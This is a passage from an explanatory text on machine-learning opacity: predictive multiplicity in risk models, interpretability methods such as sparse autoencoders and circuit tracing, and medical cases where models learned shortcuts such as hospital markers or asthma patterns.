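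### How many people get a different answer

Marx, Calmon and Ustun (2019), in *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*, used two measures to count the people affected by such differences. Ambiguity is the share of people who would get a different prediction from at least one other model of nearly the same accuracy. Discrepancy is the largest share of predictions that could change if the organisation replaced its model with one of those models.

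They applied both measures to eight American datasets on reoffending and missed court dates, and counted a model as a rival if its error rate was at most 1 percentage point above the best model's. Ambiguity ranged from 4% to 53%. In data on people scored by COMPAS, a commercial risk tool used in US courts, ambiguity was 44% and discrepancy was 17%. All of these models were simple weighted sums, like the lender's formula. Even if training always returns the same formula from the same records, another formula that is almost as accurate can give different decisions in many cases.

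The figures come from a deliberate search for models that disagree. When Marx and colleagues instead built 1,100 models by varying ordinary training settings, ambiguity in the COMPAS data fell to 10% and discrepancy to 7%. The best model on that data was also wrong about a third of the time, and a higher error rate allows equally good models to differ on more people.

In medical imaging, more accurate models tend to disagree with one another less. Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025), in *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, trained 50 models for each combination of dataset and network design, varying only the random starting weights of the last layer. For one design used to classify blood cells, the 50 models disagreed on 1.2% of the images. For another design, used on the harder task of classifying breast ultrasounds, they disagreed on 50%. Larger networks disagreed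 less when they were also more accurate.

The most reassuring recent result comes from a study of RisCanvi, a tool that prisons in Catalonia have used since 2009 to estimate the risk of reoffending. Singh and Castillo (2026), in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, built 78 possible replacements of similar accuracy. The replacements' weights differed considerably, but two picked at random gave the same prediction for a random person 91% of the time. Disagreements were concentrated among people close to the cut-off.

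The two studies partly measure different things, which helps explain why this result looks much milder than the COMPAS one. All 78 models agreed on nearly 70% of people, so about 30% would have got a different prediction from at least one model. That share, called ambiguity, is within the range Marx and colleagues found. Agreement between pairs of models is a good guide to how consistent the system is overall, but ambiguity matters more to a prisoner who wants to know whether another model would have classed him as low risk.

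Changing only the seed can also miss much of the disagreement between models. In *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act*, Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues (2026) created artificial data in which half of the cases were toss-ups. They trained 10,000 models on the same 8,000 examples, varying only seeds and settings, and the models behaved too similarly to reveal many of the toss-ups. Just 200 models, each trained on a random resample of the examples, revealed far more. The lender's records also depend partly on chance, because they reflect who happened to apply. *Observational Multiplicity* (2025) argues that any randomness in collecting data makes individual predictions vary.

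### When the seed decides

Suppose the lender trains its network 50 times with different random seeds, and all 50 versions do equally well on the test loans. Thirty refuse the applicant and 20 approve her. Frohnapfel and colleagues would give her a conflict ratio of 0.4, the share of models in the minority (at most 0.5). If the lender had used one of the 20 versions that approved her, she would have her loan. The 20 facts about her explain why her case was close, but she was refused because of a random seed.

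*Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) traces the phrase "crisis of justifiability" for this situation to a 2022 paper by Emily Black, Manish Raghavan and Solon Barocas. The lender can defend its choice of a network and that network's accuracy, but neither defence justifies refusing her, because both would also apply to a network that approves her.

Models can also agree for different reasons. *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) describes two credit-scoring models that gave identical predictions for everyone in the data, although gender influenced one and the other relied on variables such as income and tax history. If all 50 networks refused the applicant, she would know that the seed had not caused her refusal, but they could still have refused her for different reasons.

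Human judgement can stop arbitrary differences between models from affecting the people being assessed. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on 19,545 applications to a selective American university. Admissions officers saw a score from one of two similarly accurate models, chosen at random for each application. The models had learned from slightly different past data, and they put more than 70% of applicants in different tenths of the ranking. Yet a more favourable score did not meaningfully raise an applicant's chance of admission. The officers read essays and recommendation letters, and the university used no cut-off score. If a lender refuses everyone who scores below 0, no human judgement intervenes, so training the model with a different random seed can change whether an applicant is refused.

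A lender could train several networks and send the cases they disagree on to a person, as Lockfisch and colleagues recommend for patients. The lender would then know which of its decisions were arbitrary, but not how training produced any of the networks. Some researchers also see the existence of many equally good models as a reason to look for a simple one.

### Models that stay fixed and models that keep learning

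The lender's model described so far is frozen, meaning that its parameters stopped changing when training ended. Most chatbots are frozen too, so a conversation does not change their parameters. An auditor can test a frozen model without it changing between tests, and the lender can rerun an old application on it years later.

A fixed model may become outdated as the world changes. RisCanvi often lacks recent training data because working out who has reoffended is slow and complicated. In Singh and Castillo's test on people released in 2019, it missed 84% of those who returned to prison for a new crime. However, it had missed a similar share among people released from 2010 to 2014, so the model's age alone does not explain its poor results.

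Other models keep learning while in use. Suppose the lender goes back to its four-number formula and updates it with one gradient step each time a loan ends, using the same learning rate as before. If five more borrowers with the applicant's three facts repay, and no other loans end, her score rises from −0.60 to 0.02. The lender would then approve in June the application it refused in January, without anyone deciding to change the policy. To explain the January refusal, it would need a copy of the parameters from that day. And since the lender learns about repayment only from people it lends to, it would never see those five repayments if it refused everyone like her.

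## Why access to every parameter does not give the reasons for a decision

The lender's engineers can save every intermediate number that the trained network computes for the refused applicant and still not understand how it gets from her 20 facts to her score of −0.6. This is prediction opacity, and it would remain even if they fully understood how training set the weights.

### What the engineers know

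Much of the later literature starts from a definition that the philosopher Paul Humphreys gave in 2009, writing about computer simulations. A process is epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not then know all of its "epistemically relevant" elements. Opacity in this sense depends on the person and the time, so a network that is opaque today can be clear in ten years. Humphreys called a process essentially opaque if creatures like us could never know all those elements.

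Whether a system is opaque depends largely on which elements count as relevant. If they are the multiplications, a person could work through the lender's network in 34 hours, so it would not be opaque, but a large language model would be. Qwen3-32B has about 32 billion parameters and uses nearly all of them for each token (a word or piece of a word) it writes. At ten seconds per multiplication, a person would need about 10,000 years to work out one token. But a rejected loan applicant wants to know which considerations counted against her and how they combined, and the lender has no file that lists those.

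In 2020 the philosopher Kathleen Creel distinguished three levels of transparency. Functional transparency is knowing the algorithm that the system as a whole carries out. Structural transparency is knowing how the code carries out that algorithm. Run transparency is knowing what happened in a particular run of the program, with particular data on a particular machine.

The lender's engineers have the code and, as long as they keep logs, a record of the run that produced the refusal. They know the general algorithm for running a network, but it is the same for a network that recognises cats. To explain the refusal, they would need to know what procedure these 12,301 parameters carry out, for example that large debts count against a borrower unless the borrower's job is secure. A vendor who hands over the code and the logs and calls the system fully transparent has left out this procedure,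 which is what the applicant is asking about.

### Many inputs, each with a small effect

One obstacle to finding that procedure is the number of inputs, which can be large even in a model as simple in form as the lender's old formula. Burrell's example is a spam filter that gives every word in its vocabulary a weight and adds up the weights of the words in an email, ignoring their order. A person who reads a stranger's offer of a share in a fortune recognises the scam because the story is familiar. The filter has only a long list of weights, in which words as ordinary as "our" and "visit" count as signs of spam.

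Suppose an email contains 80 words from the spam filter's vocabulary. None of them adds more than 0.05 to the spam score, but the total of 1.3 is over the limit, so the email goes to the spam folder. Every weight is visible, and no word changes the effect of another, but the complete explanation is a list of 80 numbers. An explanation that lists only the ten most suspicious words accounts for at most 0.5 of the score and leaves out more than half of it.

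### Inputs that change each other's effect

In a network, the inputs also interact. A neuron might have two yes-or-no inputs, one for a large debt and one for a new job. It gives each a weight of 1 and has a bias of −1, and its activation function turns negative totals into zero. The neuron therefore outputs 1 when both facts are present and 0 otherwise. If its output has a weight of −1.2 in the score, the neuron lowers an applicant's score by 1.2 points for the combination of a large debt and a new job, but not for either alone.

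Suppose that, through other neurons, the debt alone takes away 0.5 points and the new job alone takes away 0.3, but an applicant with both loses 2 points. Any figure for the debt's share of that loss would be arbitrary, because 1.2 of the points are lost only when the two occur together. Twenty inputs form 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three, and the network can use any of these combinations. Under the old formula, the clerk's statement that the applicant's debts took away 2 points was true of everyone with the same debts. A similar statement about the network may hold only for people who share her other 19 facts.

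### Features that match no human concept

Interactions are harder to follow because the intermediate steps don't mean anything to people. Burrell's other example is a small neural network that reads handwritten digits. Its inputs are the brightness values of the 400 pixels in a 20-by-20 picture. Someone explaining why a mark is an 8 would mention its two closed loops. When Burrell displayed the weights of the network's hidden neurons as pictures, they showed only patches of light and dark, with no loops or bars.

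But Burrell's network was tiny, and larger ones can be easier to interpret. In Inception v1, the image-recognition model with the neuron for cars and cats, researchers have found neurons that respond to curves at a particular angle and others that respond to dogs' heads. People can name these features, or things the model represents internally. The mismatch that Burrell described is therefore a matter of degree, and anyone explaining a decision needs to know how much of the network is as hard to interpret as her digit reader.

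### How four neurons can hold six features

A neuron that responds to several apparently unrelated things is called polysemantic. For years, the leading explanation for such neurons was superposition, the idea that a network with more features than neurons represents each feature as a pattern across several neurons, and that these patterns overlap.

Suppose the lender's network tracks six features of applicants with only four neurons, using a different pair of neurons for each:

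| Feature | Neurons that output 1 |
|---|---|
| Seasonal work | 1 and 2 |
| Recent house move | 1 and 3 |
| Large one-off payment | 1 and 4 |
| Student debts | 2 and 3 |
| Several credit cards | 2 and 4 |
| Shared bank account | 3 and 4 |

Neuron 1 responds to seasonal work, house moves and one-off payments, so an engineer who studied it alone would find no sensible label for it. A neuron in the next layer can still detect seasonal work by adding the outputs of neurons 1 and 2 and subtracting 1. After the activation function, the result is 1 for a seasonal worker and 0 for someone with any one of the other features.

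The scheme fails when two features occur together. An applicant with seasonal work and a shared bank account switches on all four neurons, and so does one with student debts and a large one-off payment. The next layer receives the same input for both applicants, and detectors for all six features would read 1. But if each feature occurs independently in 1% of applicants, only about one applicant in 700 has two or more. A network can therefore use fewer neurons and make only rare mistakes, but its engineers cannot interpret any of those neurons on its own.

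### Sparse autoencoders

If superposition is the problem, the remedy is to recover the features from the overlapping patterns. Researchers have mostly used a sparse autoencoder for this. It is a second network, which they train to rewrite the outputs of a layer of neurons as a combination of a few features from a long list. A common version of its loss is:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ

Here x is the list of neuron outputs, x̂ is the autoencoder's reconstruction of it, and fᵢ is the strength of feature i. The first term grows when the reconstruction is poor, the second grows when it uses many features, and the researchers choose λ to set the balance between them. Given enough applicants, an autoencoder trained on the four neurons above should learn something close to the six features. Neither term measures whether people can name a feature, so researchers name each one themselves by looking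 at the texts that activate it.

In 2024, researchers at Anthropic trained an autoencoder with 34 million features on Claude 3 Sonnet, one of the company's commercial models. One feature responded to the Golden Gate Bridge, and when the researchers amplified it, the model brought the bridge into unrelated answers. The set of features still had large gaps. The model could name every London borough, but the researchers found features for only about 60% of them.

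*Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* (2024) expressed the gaps in terms of computing power. It estimated that when researchers replaced the original numbers in a language model with an autoencoder's reconstruction, the model usually predicted text no better than one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computation. This was a rough extrapolation about the autoencoders of 2024, but it is still a useful way to think about coverage, because the model had been using whatever the reconstruction left out.

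Researchers can also find features that mean nothing. In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people, and the standard analysis found brain areas that seemed to respond. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) argues that research on neural networks has the same weakness. Sparse autoencoders and several other methods can produce plausible explanations of networks that have random weights and so have learned nothing. A plausible label for a feature is therefore weak evidence until someone has checked that the same method would not produce one for a random network.

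A label can also be right in some conditions and wrong in others. Autoencoders treat each feature as a direction, a fixed pattern of changes to many neurons that can be applied more or less strongly. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) trained a single direction that steered a language model towards four different tasks, depending only on how strongly he applied it. He also made two directions that each steered the model towards one task but, when added together, steered it towards an unrelated one. Hewitt built these cases deliberately, so they do not show how often ordinary features behave this way, but they do show that a direction's meaning can change with its strength.

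### Circuit tracing

A list of features shows, at best, what a calculation works with. To explain a particular answer, researchers also need the steps of the calculation, and circuit tracing is a family of methods for finding them. In the version Anthropic published in 2025, researchers built a replacement for the model's layers of neurons out of more readable features. Then, for one prompt at a time, they drew a graph of which features strengthened or weakened which others in producing the next word.

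In one test, the researchers prompted the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph showed features for Dallas activating features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to produce "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California ones, the output changed to "Sacramento". This is much stronger evidence than a plausible label, because they had predicted the result before making the change.

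The method's developers report that it gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then it captured only a fraction of what the model was doing. A prompt of a few dozen words could take a person hours to analyse. A loan application with supporting documents runs to thousands of words, and the lender may handle hundreds a day.

The replacement layers add uncertainty, because the steps found in them might differ from those in the original model. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) showed in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that researchers can sometimes do without these layers by tracing circuits directly through a model's own neurons, which gave as compact a description as autoencoder features did. One of their test cases was subject-verb agreement, which is very different from a judgement about credit.

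### Networks trained to be sparse

In their November 2025 work on sparse circuits, OpenAI researchers trained new small language models instead of untangling a finished one. They forced nearly all the weights to be zero, so that each neuron had only a few connections. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand was nonzero.

One of these models had learned to close quoted text in a computer program with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The researchers could describe the whole mechanism. One neuron detects a quotation mark, and another registers whether it is single or double. A later step copies that type from the opening mark to the end of the text. The model could still do the task when the researchers removed everything else, but failed when they removed these few parts.

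This is close to the clerk's explanation of the old formula, but it covers very little. The team chose 20 simple tasks by hand and had only partial accounts of more complicated behaviour. OpenAI acknowledged that much of what even these small models compute remained unexplained. Sparse models also needed 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary ones of similar ability, so nobody is likely to build a commercial chatbot this way soon.

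### Are ordinary neurons readable after all?

Sparse autoencoders and sparse training are both responses to the belief that ordinary neurons are hopelessly tangled. Cammarata, one of the researchers who had established that belief, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) that it was wrong.

Part of Cammarata's essay revisits a circuit that he and Chris Olah found in Inception v1 in 2019, in which a car feature seemed to spread into a set of neurons for dogs. The circuit became the standard illustration of superposition. Cammarata now points out that nothing later in the network recovers the car feature from that combination, and that to his knowledge nobody has published a second circuit like it. He also retrained Inception v1 with an improved design, keeping its size and training data the same. Almost none of the neurons in the original's last layer were easy to interpret,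 but 99–100% of them were in the new version.

As an alternative to superposition, he proposes that most neurons that look polysemantic grew outwards from one idea. He watched a neuron in a language model that first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". An engineer who saw only the finished neuron would think it detected unrelated things.

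Cammarata's best-known figures come from a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B. A neuron in such a model can output positive or negative numbers, and he counts each sign separately, calling it a pole. He estimates that roughly 90% of poles have one main function, another 7% have two related functions, and only 2–4% are not yet understood. In 2023, a project he had started at OpenAI found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

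The 1.7% and 90% figures are not directly comparable. The 2023 project used GPT-4 to describe neurons in GPT-2, a model from 2019, and counted a neuron as interpretable if its description predicted its behaviour well enough. The 2026 audit used better tools on a much newer model, and it allows a pole with one main function to have minor related ones. For example, one neuron responds strongly to the *Titanic* and weakly to sea voyages and steam engines. Whether that is one function or three is a matter of taste, and Cammarata himself says that the percentage depends on such choices and should be treated only as a rough guide.

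Four days after the essay appeared, Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) summarised the reactions that MIT Technology Review had collected. Potts called the essay little more than a hunch and objected that it did not make the underlying problems any easier. Hilton, who put researchers' understanding of the top models below 0.01%, thought the essay gave the public an unrealistic picture of the field. Nanda found the work interesting but did not think it changed the big picture of interpretability much. Cammarata agreed that some readers had taken his claims too far.

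*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the technical companion to the essay, was published on 10 November and made the complaint about a hunch harder to sustain. The team studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a "mixture-of-experts" model, which divides most of its neurons into groups called experts and sends each token to only a few experts. When they switched off the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations at each step, the model's loss rose by only 2.9%. Most of the neurons had a single role, or one role that mattered far more than the rest, although the team accepts that some are genuinely polysemantic.

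They also tested whether their descriptions of neurons could predict when the neurons fire. Given a description, another model could distinguish passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. This test is easy, because even a description as loose as "American states" would pick out most passages that activate a neuron for Colorado. In a harder test, they switched a neuron off and substituted the strong activations that its description predicted. This repaired 73% of the damage that could be repaired, so the descriptions captured much, but not all, of what the model was using.

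Work from outside the company supports part of the case. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, examined both what activates neurons and what they add to a model's output. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B adds the name "John" for both the author of the fourth Gospel and a password-cracking program called John the Ripper. The inputs that activate this neuron seem unrelated, but it adds the same name each time.

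Superposition may also survive in a part of the model that these studies did not mainly examine. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects neurons to be largely free of it, because having it everywhere would create too much noise. She thinks something like it does occur in the residual stream, the running list of numbers that each layer reads from and adds to, where compression is much more necessary. If she is right, Cammarata's neurons could be free of superposition while the information passed between them would still have to be separated into its parts. This is her current belief, based partly on work with toy models.

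Goodfire, a startup backed by Anthropic, has a commercial interest in the answer because its technology is meant to work out why AI models behave as they do. The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reported that OpenAI had considered buying the company. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, took a particular interest in Cammarata's work during those talks. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Goodfire as one of four outside organisations that would assess OpenAI's models and safeguards from within the company.

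Goodfire therefore stands to gain if buyers and regulators believe that networks are readable. Shone and Dunlap did their study in a programme run by Anthropic, which also has a stake in Goodfire's success. These interests do not make the results wrong, and other researchers can repeat the measurements on models whose weights are public. Some have begun to, and their results bear on a question that the argument about single neurons does not settle.

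### From readable parts to an explained decision

Engineers can understand what a neuron does without understanding the decision it contributes to. Suppose the lender's engineers find an accurate label for every neuron in the network's last hidden layer. For the refused applicant, 20 of these neurons each subtract 0.12 points, and the other neurons and the constant add 1.8, so her score is −0.6. Switching off any one of the 20 leaves her refused, but switching off any five raises her score to 0, and she gets the loan. There are 15,504 such groups of five, and the engineers could name any of them as the reason she was refused.

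Real models also spread their computation across many neurons. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. They add that these neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact. If most of the applicant's 20 neurons responded to signs of irregular income, "your income is too irregular" might be a fair summary, but someone would still have to check that it accurately described the network's computation.

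The number of neurons involved also grows with the size of the model. In November 2026, inneratom-ai, a pseudonymous group on the online forum LessWrong, applied the companion paper's test to 23 models in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*. The group counted how many neurons each model had to keep for each token to stay within the same 2.9% rise in loss. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, which fits the claim that a small part of a network accounts for most of its performance. But the largest model has 36 times as many neurons, so the number it needed rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. At ten seconds each, an engineer would need 33 days without a break to read descriptions of the neurons needed for one token.

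The other three families of ordinary models, those without experts, showed the same pattern, though the rise ranged from sixfold in Qwen3 to 1.4-fold in Granite. Goodfire's test model also has an expert that is always switched on, which Tigges and colleagues left unchanged. When the group included that expert in the count, they found that the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons, not the 7.8% that the headline result implies. These are early results from a short post, but the basic measurement is simple to repeat.

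The counts probably overstate how many neurons an explanation would need, because preserving a model's predictions in general also requires neurons for grammar, spelling and much else unrelated to why it approved or refused someone. Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, used 10 million prompts to look for small groups of neurons in Llama-3.1-8B that do one recognisable job. They found six neurons that handle the rule that a word after "an" begins with a vowel. When they switched those six off, the probability of the model's preferred next word changed by 0.42 on average. It changed by only 0.08 when they switched off all 86,016 neurons in the same layers except those six and four general-purpose neurons that rank among the most important on more than a fifth of all prompts.

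Groups like this explain a language model's behaviour very well, and Shilov and colleagues found thousands of them. But groups of up to 128 neurons accounted for the contribution of at least one layer on only 10.3% of new prompts, and for that of twelve or more of the model's 32 layers on only 3.3%. The researchers note that their search may have missed some groups, and that other computations may not be carried out by a few neurons. The groups they describe mostly handle tasks such as grammar, closing brackets and addition. Assessing whether someone will repay a loan probably draws on many such tasks at once.

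All these figures depend on the text that researchers choose to test. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) asks how accurate descriptions of neurons would be on unfamiliar patterns, nonsense or prompts designed to make a model misbehave, since people most need an explanation in those cases. The post also proposes that an account of a model's workings should predict its behaviour better than reading the prompt does. The lender could test its engineers' account of the neurons this way. It could give one group of loan officers the application forms and another group both the forms and the account, then ask each group to predict whom the network will refuse. If the second group did no better, the account would be of little use to the applicant, even if the neurons were labelled accurately.

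## Cases in which builders found out late what their model had learned

Opacity matters partly because a model can do well on test data for bad reasons. In several well-documented cases, most of them medical, a model's good results depended on something its builders had not intended and did not notice at first.

Many of these cases involve shortcut learning, in which a model relies on something that accompanies the right answer in its training data but is not what the builders wanted it to detect. Nautilus' *Is Artificial Intelligence Permanently Inscrutable?* describes a network that answered questions about photographs almost as well as the best humans. Its builders could track which part of a picture it examined. When they asked whether a window had drapes, the network checked the bottom of the picture for a bed instead of looking for a window, apparently because the windows with drapes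 in its training photographs were in bedrooms.

The medical studies below measure accuracy by AUC (area under the curve), the chance that a model scores a randomly chosen patient with a condition higher than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

### Asthma and the risk of dying from pneumonia

In the mid-1990s, a large American project tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, report that neural networks were the most accurate models, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. A less accurate model was a set of rules that people could read. One rule was that pneumonia patients with asthma were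 less likely to die than other pneumonia patients.

The records did contain this pattern. Hospitals usually sent asthmatics with pneumonia straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. Caruana (2017), in *Transparent ML*, adds that asthmatics also tend to seek care sooner. But a hospital that sent asthmatics home because of their low predicted risk would have withheld the intensive care that kept their risk low.

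The researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned the same pattern. They knew how to correct it, for instance by retraining without the asthma variable, but they rejected the networks because they couldn't tell what else was wrong. If pregnant women had also received especially aggressive treatment, for example, a network might recommend sending them home. They chose logistic regression instead. It had also learned that asthma lowers risk, but they could find and change its weight on asthma.

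The builders could have checked the networks for this particular fault without understanding how they worked, by running each patient's record twice, once with asthma and once without. The data that Caruana and colleagues later reused had 46 input variables, few enough to try each in turn. But those variables also form 1,035 pairs, and a doctor would still have to judge which effects were dangerous.

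In 2015, Caruana and colleagues fitted an additive model, whose terms a person can inspect one at a time, to data on 14,199 of the project's patients. Its AUC was 0.857, slightly better than logistic regression's 0.843. It learned the asthma pattern again and also linked chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain to lower risk. Nobody in the original project had noticed those two patterns, and Caruana and colleagues suspect that earlier or more aggressive care explains them as well.

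In the slides for *Friends Dont Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, Caruana (2022) adds heart disease and obstructed airways to the list. He notes that the model would suit a health insurer but would need repair before being used to decide on treatment. He also notes that such patterns raise a model's accuracy on test data. The test patients received the same care as the training patients, so a model that had learned the true risk to untreated asthmatics would have scored worse.

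### A pneumonia detector that recognised the hospital

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) tested whether a network that detects pneumonia on chest X-rays would work in a hospital that had supplied none of its training data. They trained the network on X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center. Its AUC was 0.931 on new images from those two hospitals, but only 0.815 on images from Indiana.

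The network could score well without detecting pneumonia if it recognized which hospital an X-ray came from. About 34% of Mount Sinai's X-rays showed pneumonia, compared with 1.2% of the NIH's. Zech and colleagues tested a rule that used only the hospital's pneumonia rate to make predictions, and it reached an AUC of 0.861.

They also trained a network to identify the hospital, and it was right for 99.95% of the NIH images. One clue was a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the picture to mark the patient's left or right side. Covering the token would not have stopped the network from identifying the hospital. When the researchers divided NIH images into 49 regions, on average about 36 of them were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

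To test whether the network exploited the difference in pneumonia rates, they varied the rates and kept the total number of cases the same:

| Pneumonia rate in training images | AUC at the same two hospitals | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 5% at both hospitals | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9.9% at Mount Sinai, 0.1% at the NIH | 0.899 | 0.641 |

The uneven data made the network look much better at the hospitals that supplied its training data and probably made it worse elsewhere. The Indiana figures are imprecise because only 39 images in that collection showed pneumonia, but the pattern is hard to explain any other way.

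The researchers could see that something was wrong without the Indiana data. When they scored the original network on each hospital separately, its AUC was 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at the NIH, both far below the 0.931 for the two together. Recognising the hospital can raise the score only when the images come from more than one hospital.

Training a model for a single hospital does not remove the problem either. Another network could tell whether a portable X-ray came from Mount Sinai's inpatient wards or its emergency department, and made no mistakes on 6,254 test images. Zech and colleagues discovered why only by looking through the images. The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and the hospital's archive stored the emergency department's images with black and white reversed. Pneumonia was more common on the wards, so a model could use these differences to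 help predict it.

Later work has found the same weakness. *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability* (Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues, 2024) reports that the AUC of a COVID-19 model fell from 0.76 to 0.67 on a second set of patients from the same institution. *Improving Performance, Robustness, and Fairness of Radiographic AI Models* (2025) still lists poor results at new hospitals as a major concern. *The Case for Local AI Development* (2026), which discusses software for detecting tuberculosis and silicosis in former miners in southern Africa, warns that marginalised groups usually suffer most when a model is used on a population unlike the one it was trained on.

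### COVID-19 detectors that relied on markers and posture

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, many research groups published networks that seemed to detect the disease on chest X-rays with high accuracy. The groups often took their positive images from an online collection, built largely from figures in scientific publications, and their negative images from a hospital archive. Any consistent difference between the two sources therefore perfectly separated the positive images from the negative ones.

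DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt models that detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays, using 408 positive images from an online collection and 112,120 negative ones from the NIH. They also trained models on a second dataset, in which the positive and negative images came from the same region of Spain. Both sets of models had AUCs above 0.99 on new images from the dataset they were trained on, but only between 0.70 and 0.76 on the other dataset.

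To find out what the models relied on, DeGrave and colleagues used saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most influence the output. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but also left and right markers, arrows and the corners of the picture. Since a highlighted area is only a clue, they also edited the images. In one test, they swapped the markers between a positive and a negative X-ray, and reported that the model's probability of COVID-19 for the negative patient rose from about one in a million to about 50%. The positive patient's probability stayed close to 99%, so the marker was not the only thing the model used. Moving a patient's shoulders to the top corners of the picture also raised the predicted odds of COVID-19.

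DeGrave and colleagues warn that outside testing can miss some shortcuts. Their networks could identify a patient's sex at new hospitals, so if more men than women had COVID-19 everywhere, a model could gain accuracy everywhere by recognising men. They conclude that hospitals should require explanations before using such a model, but their study supports a more modest conclusion. The outside test revealed that the models were unreliable, and the maps and edited images then helped to show why.

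These models probably harmed few patients. The University of Washington's Allen School (2021) reported that several hospitals had installed one of them, COVID-Net, but that it was unclear whether they used it for diagnosis or only for research. DeGrave thought clinical use was rare or nonexistent, since doctors normally relied on laboratory tests.

Janizek told Physics World, in *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, that changing a network's design had made little difference, while better data had helped a lot. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (2023) supports him. It found telltale differences in sharpness and contrast between positive and negative images in COVIDx, a public dataset assembled by computer scientists, but not in three datasets curated by medical professionals. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control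 of Chest Radiographs* (2025) offers developers a free tool for finding problems in a dataset before they train a model on it.

### Race in X-rays

Models given only chest X-rays had wrongly classed Black and female patients as healthy more often than white and male patients, although radiologists generally believe that they cannot tell a patient's race from an X-ray. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) tested whether networks could recognise race directly by training them to predict the race that patients had reported. The networks reached AUCs of 0.91 to 0.99 on X-rays.

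The team then looked for an ordinary explanation. Body-mass index alone predicted race with an AUC of only 0.55, and a combination of age, sex, disease and body build reached 0.65. The networks still predicted race well after the researchers removed bone-density information. *Reading Race* (Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues, 2021), an earlier version of the study, describes images filtered so heavily that radiologists could not tell they were X-rays, though networks could still predict race from them. Five radiologists examined saliency maps, but no part of the body consistently accounted for the predictions.

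Hospitals have no diagnostic use for a network trained to predict race, so Banerjee and colleagues also tested one trained only to detect disease. They replaced its last layer with a new one trained to predict race, keeping the other weights fixed. The new layer identified Black patients with an AUC of 0.86, so the disease network's internal values contained a good deal of information about race. This does not show that the network used the information in its diagnoses, because its original last layer might have ignored it.

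Results vary by type of scan. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* (2022) studied ultrasound videos of the heart. Its models could predict age and sex at other institutions, but their predictions of race were less accurate and did not carry over well. The race predictions seemed to come from other characteristics that happened to differ between racial groups. For X-rays, *Drop the shortcuts* (2024) found that altering the training images made race harder for models to detect and their results fairer.

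The problem has also appeared in newer, general-purpose models, which are meant to diagnose a very wide range of conditions at expert level. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* (2025) tested a leading model of this kind for chest X-rays on five public datasets from several countries, and found that it missed disease more often in women, younger patients and Black patients. The gaps were larger than those of board-certified radiologists, so it is unlikely that these patients' X-rays were simply harder to read. The model also encoded race far better than radiologists could recognise it.

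### How the hidden rules came to light

| Case | What revealed the problem | Would an overall score at another hospital have revealed it? |
|---|---|---|
| Asthma | Reading a simpler model trained on the same records | Probably not, if that hospital also treated asthmatics intensively |
| Hospital recognition | Testing on outside data, and scoring each hospital separately | Yes |
| COVID-19 | Testing on outside data, followed by saliency maps and edited images | Yes, but not every shortcut behind it |
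| Race | Comparing errors between groups, then training networks to predict race | No |
| General-purpose X-ray model | Comparing missed diagnoses between groups and with radiologists | No |

In the hospital and COVID-19 cases, high accuracy on the builders' own test data hid the faults. Testing on outside data revealed both without anyone having to explain the models, and scoring each hospital separately would have been enough to reveal the fault in the hospital case. Post-hoc explanations, which a separate method computes after a model has produced its output, were most useful once researchers already suspected a problem. They identified the COVID-19 markers but could not locate the signs of race.

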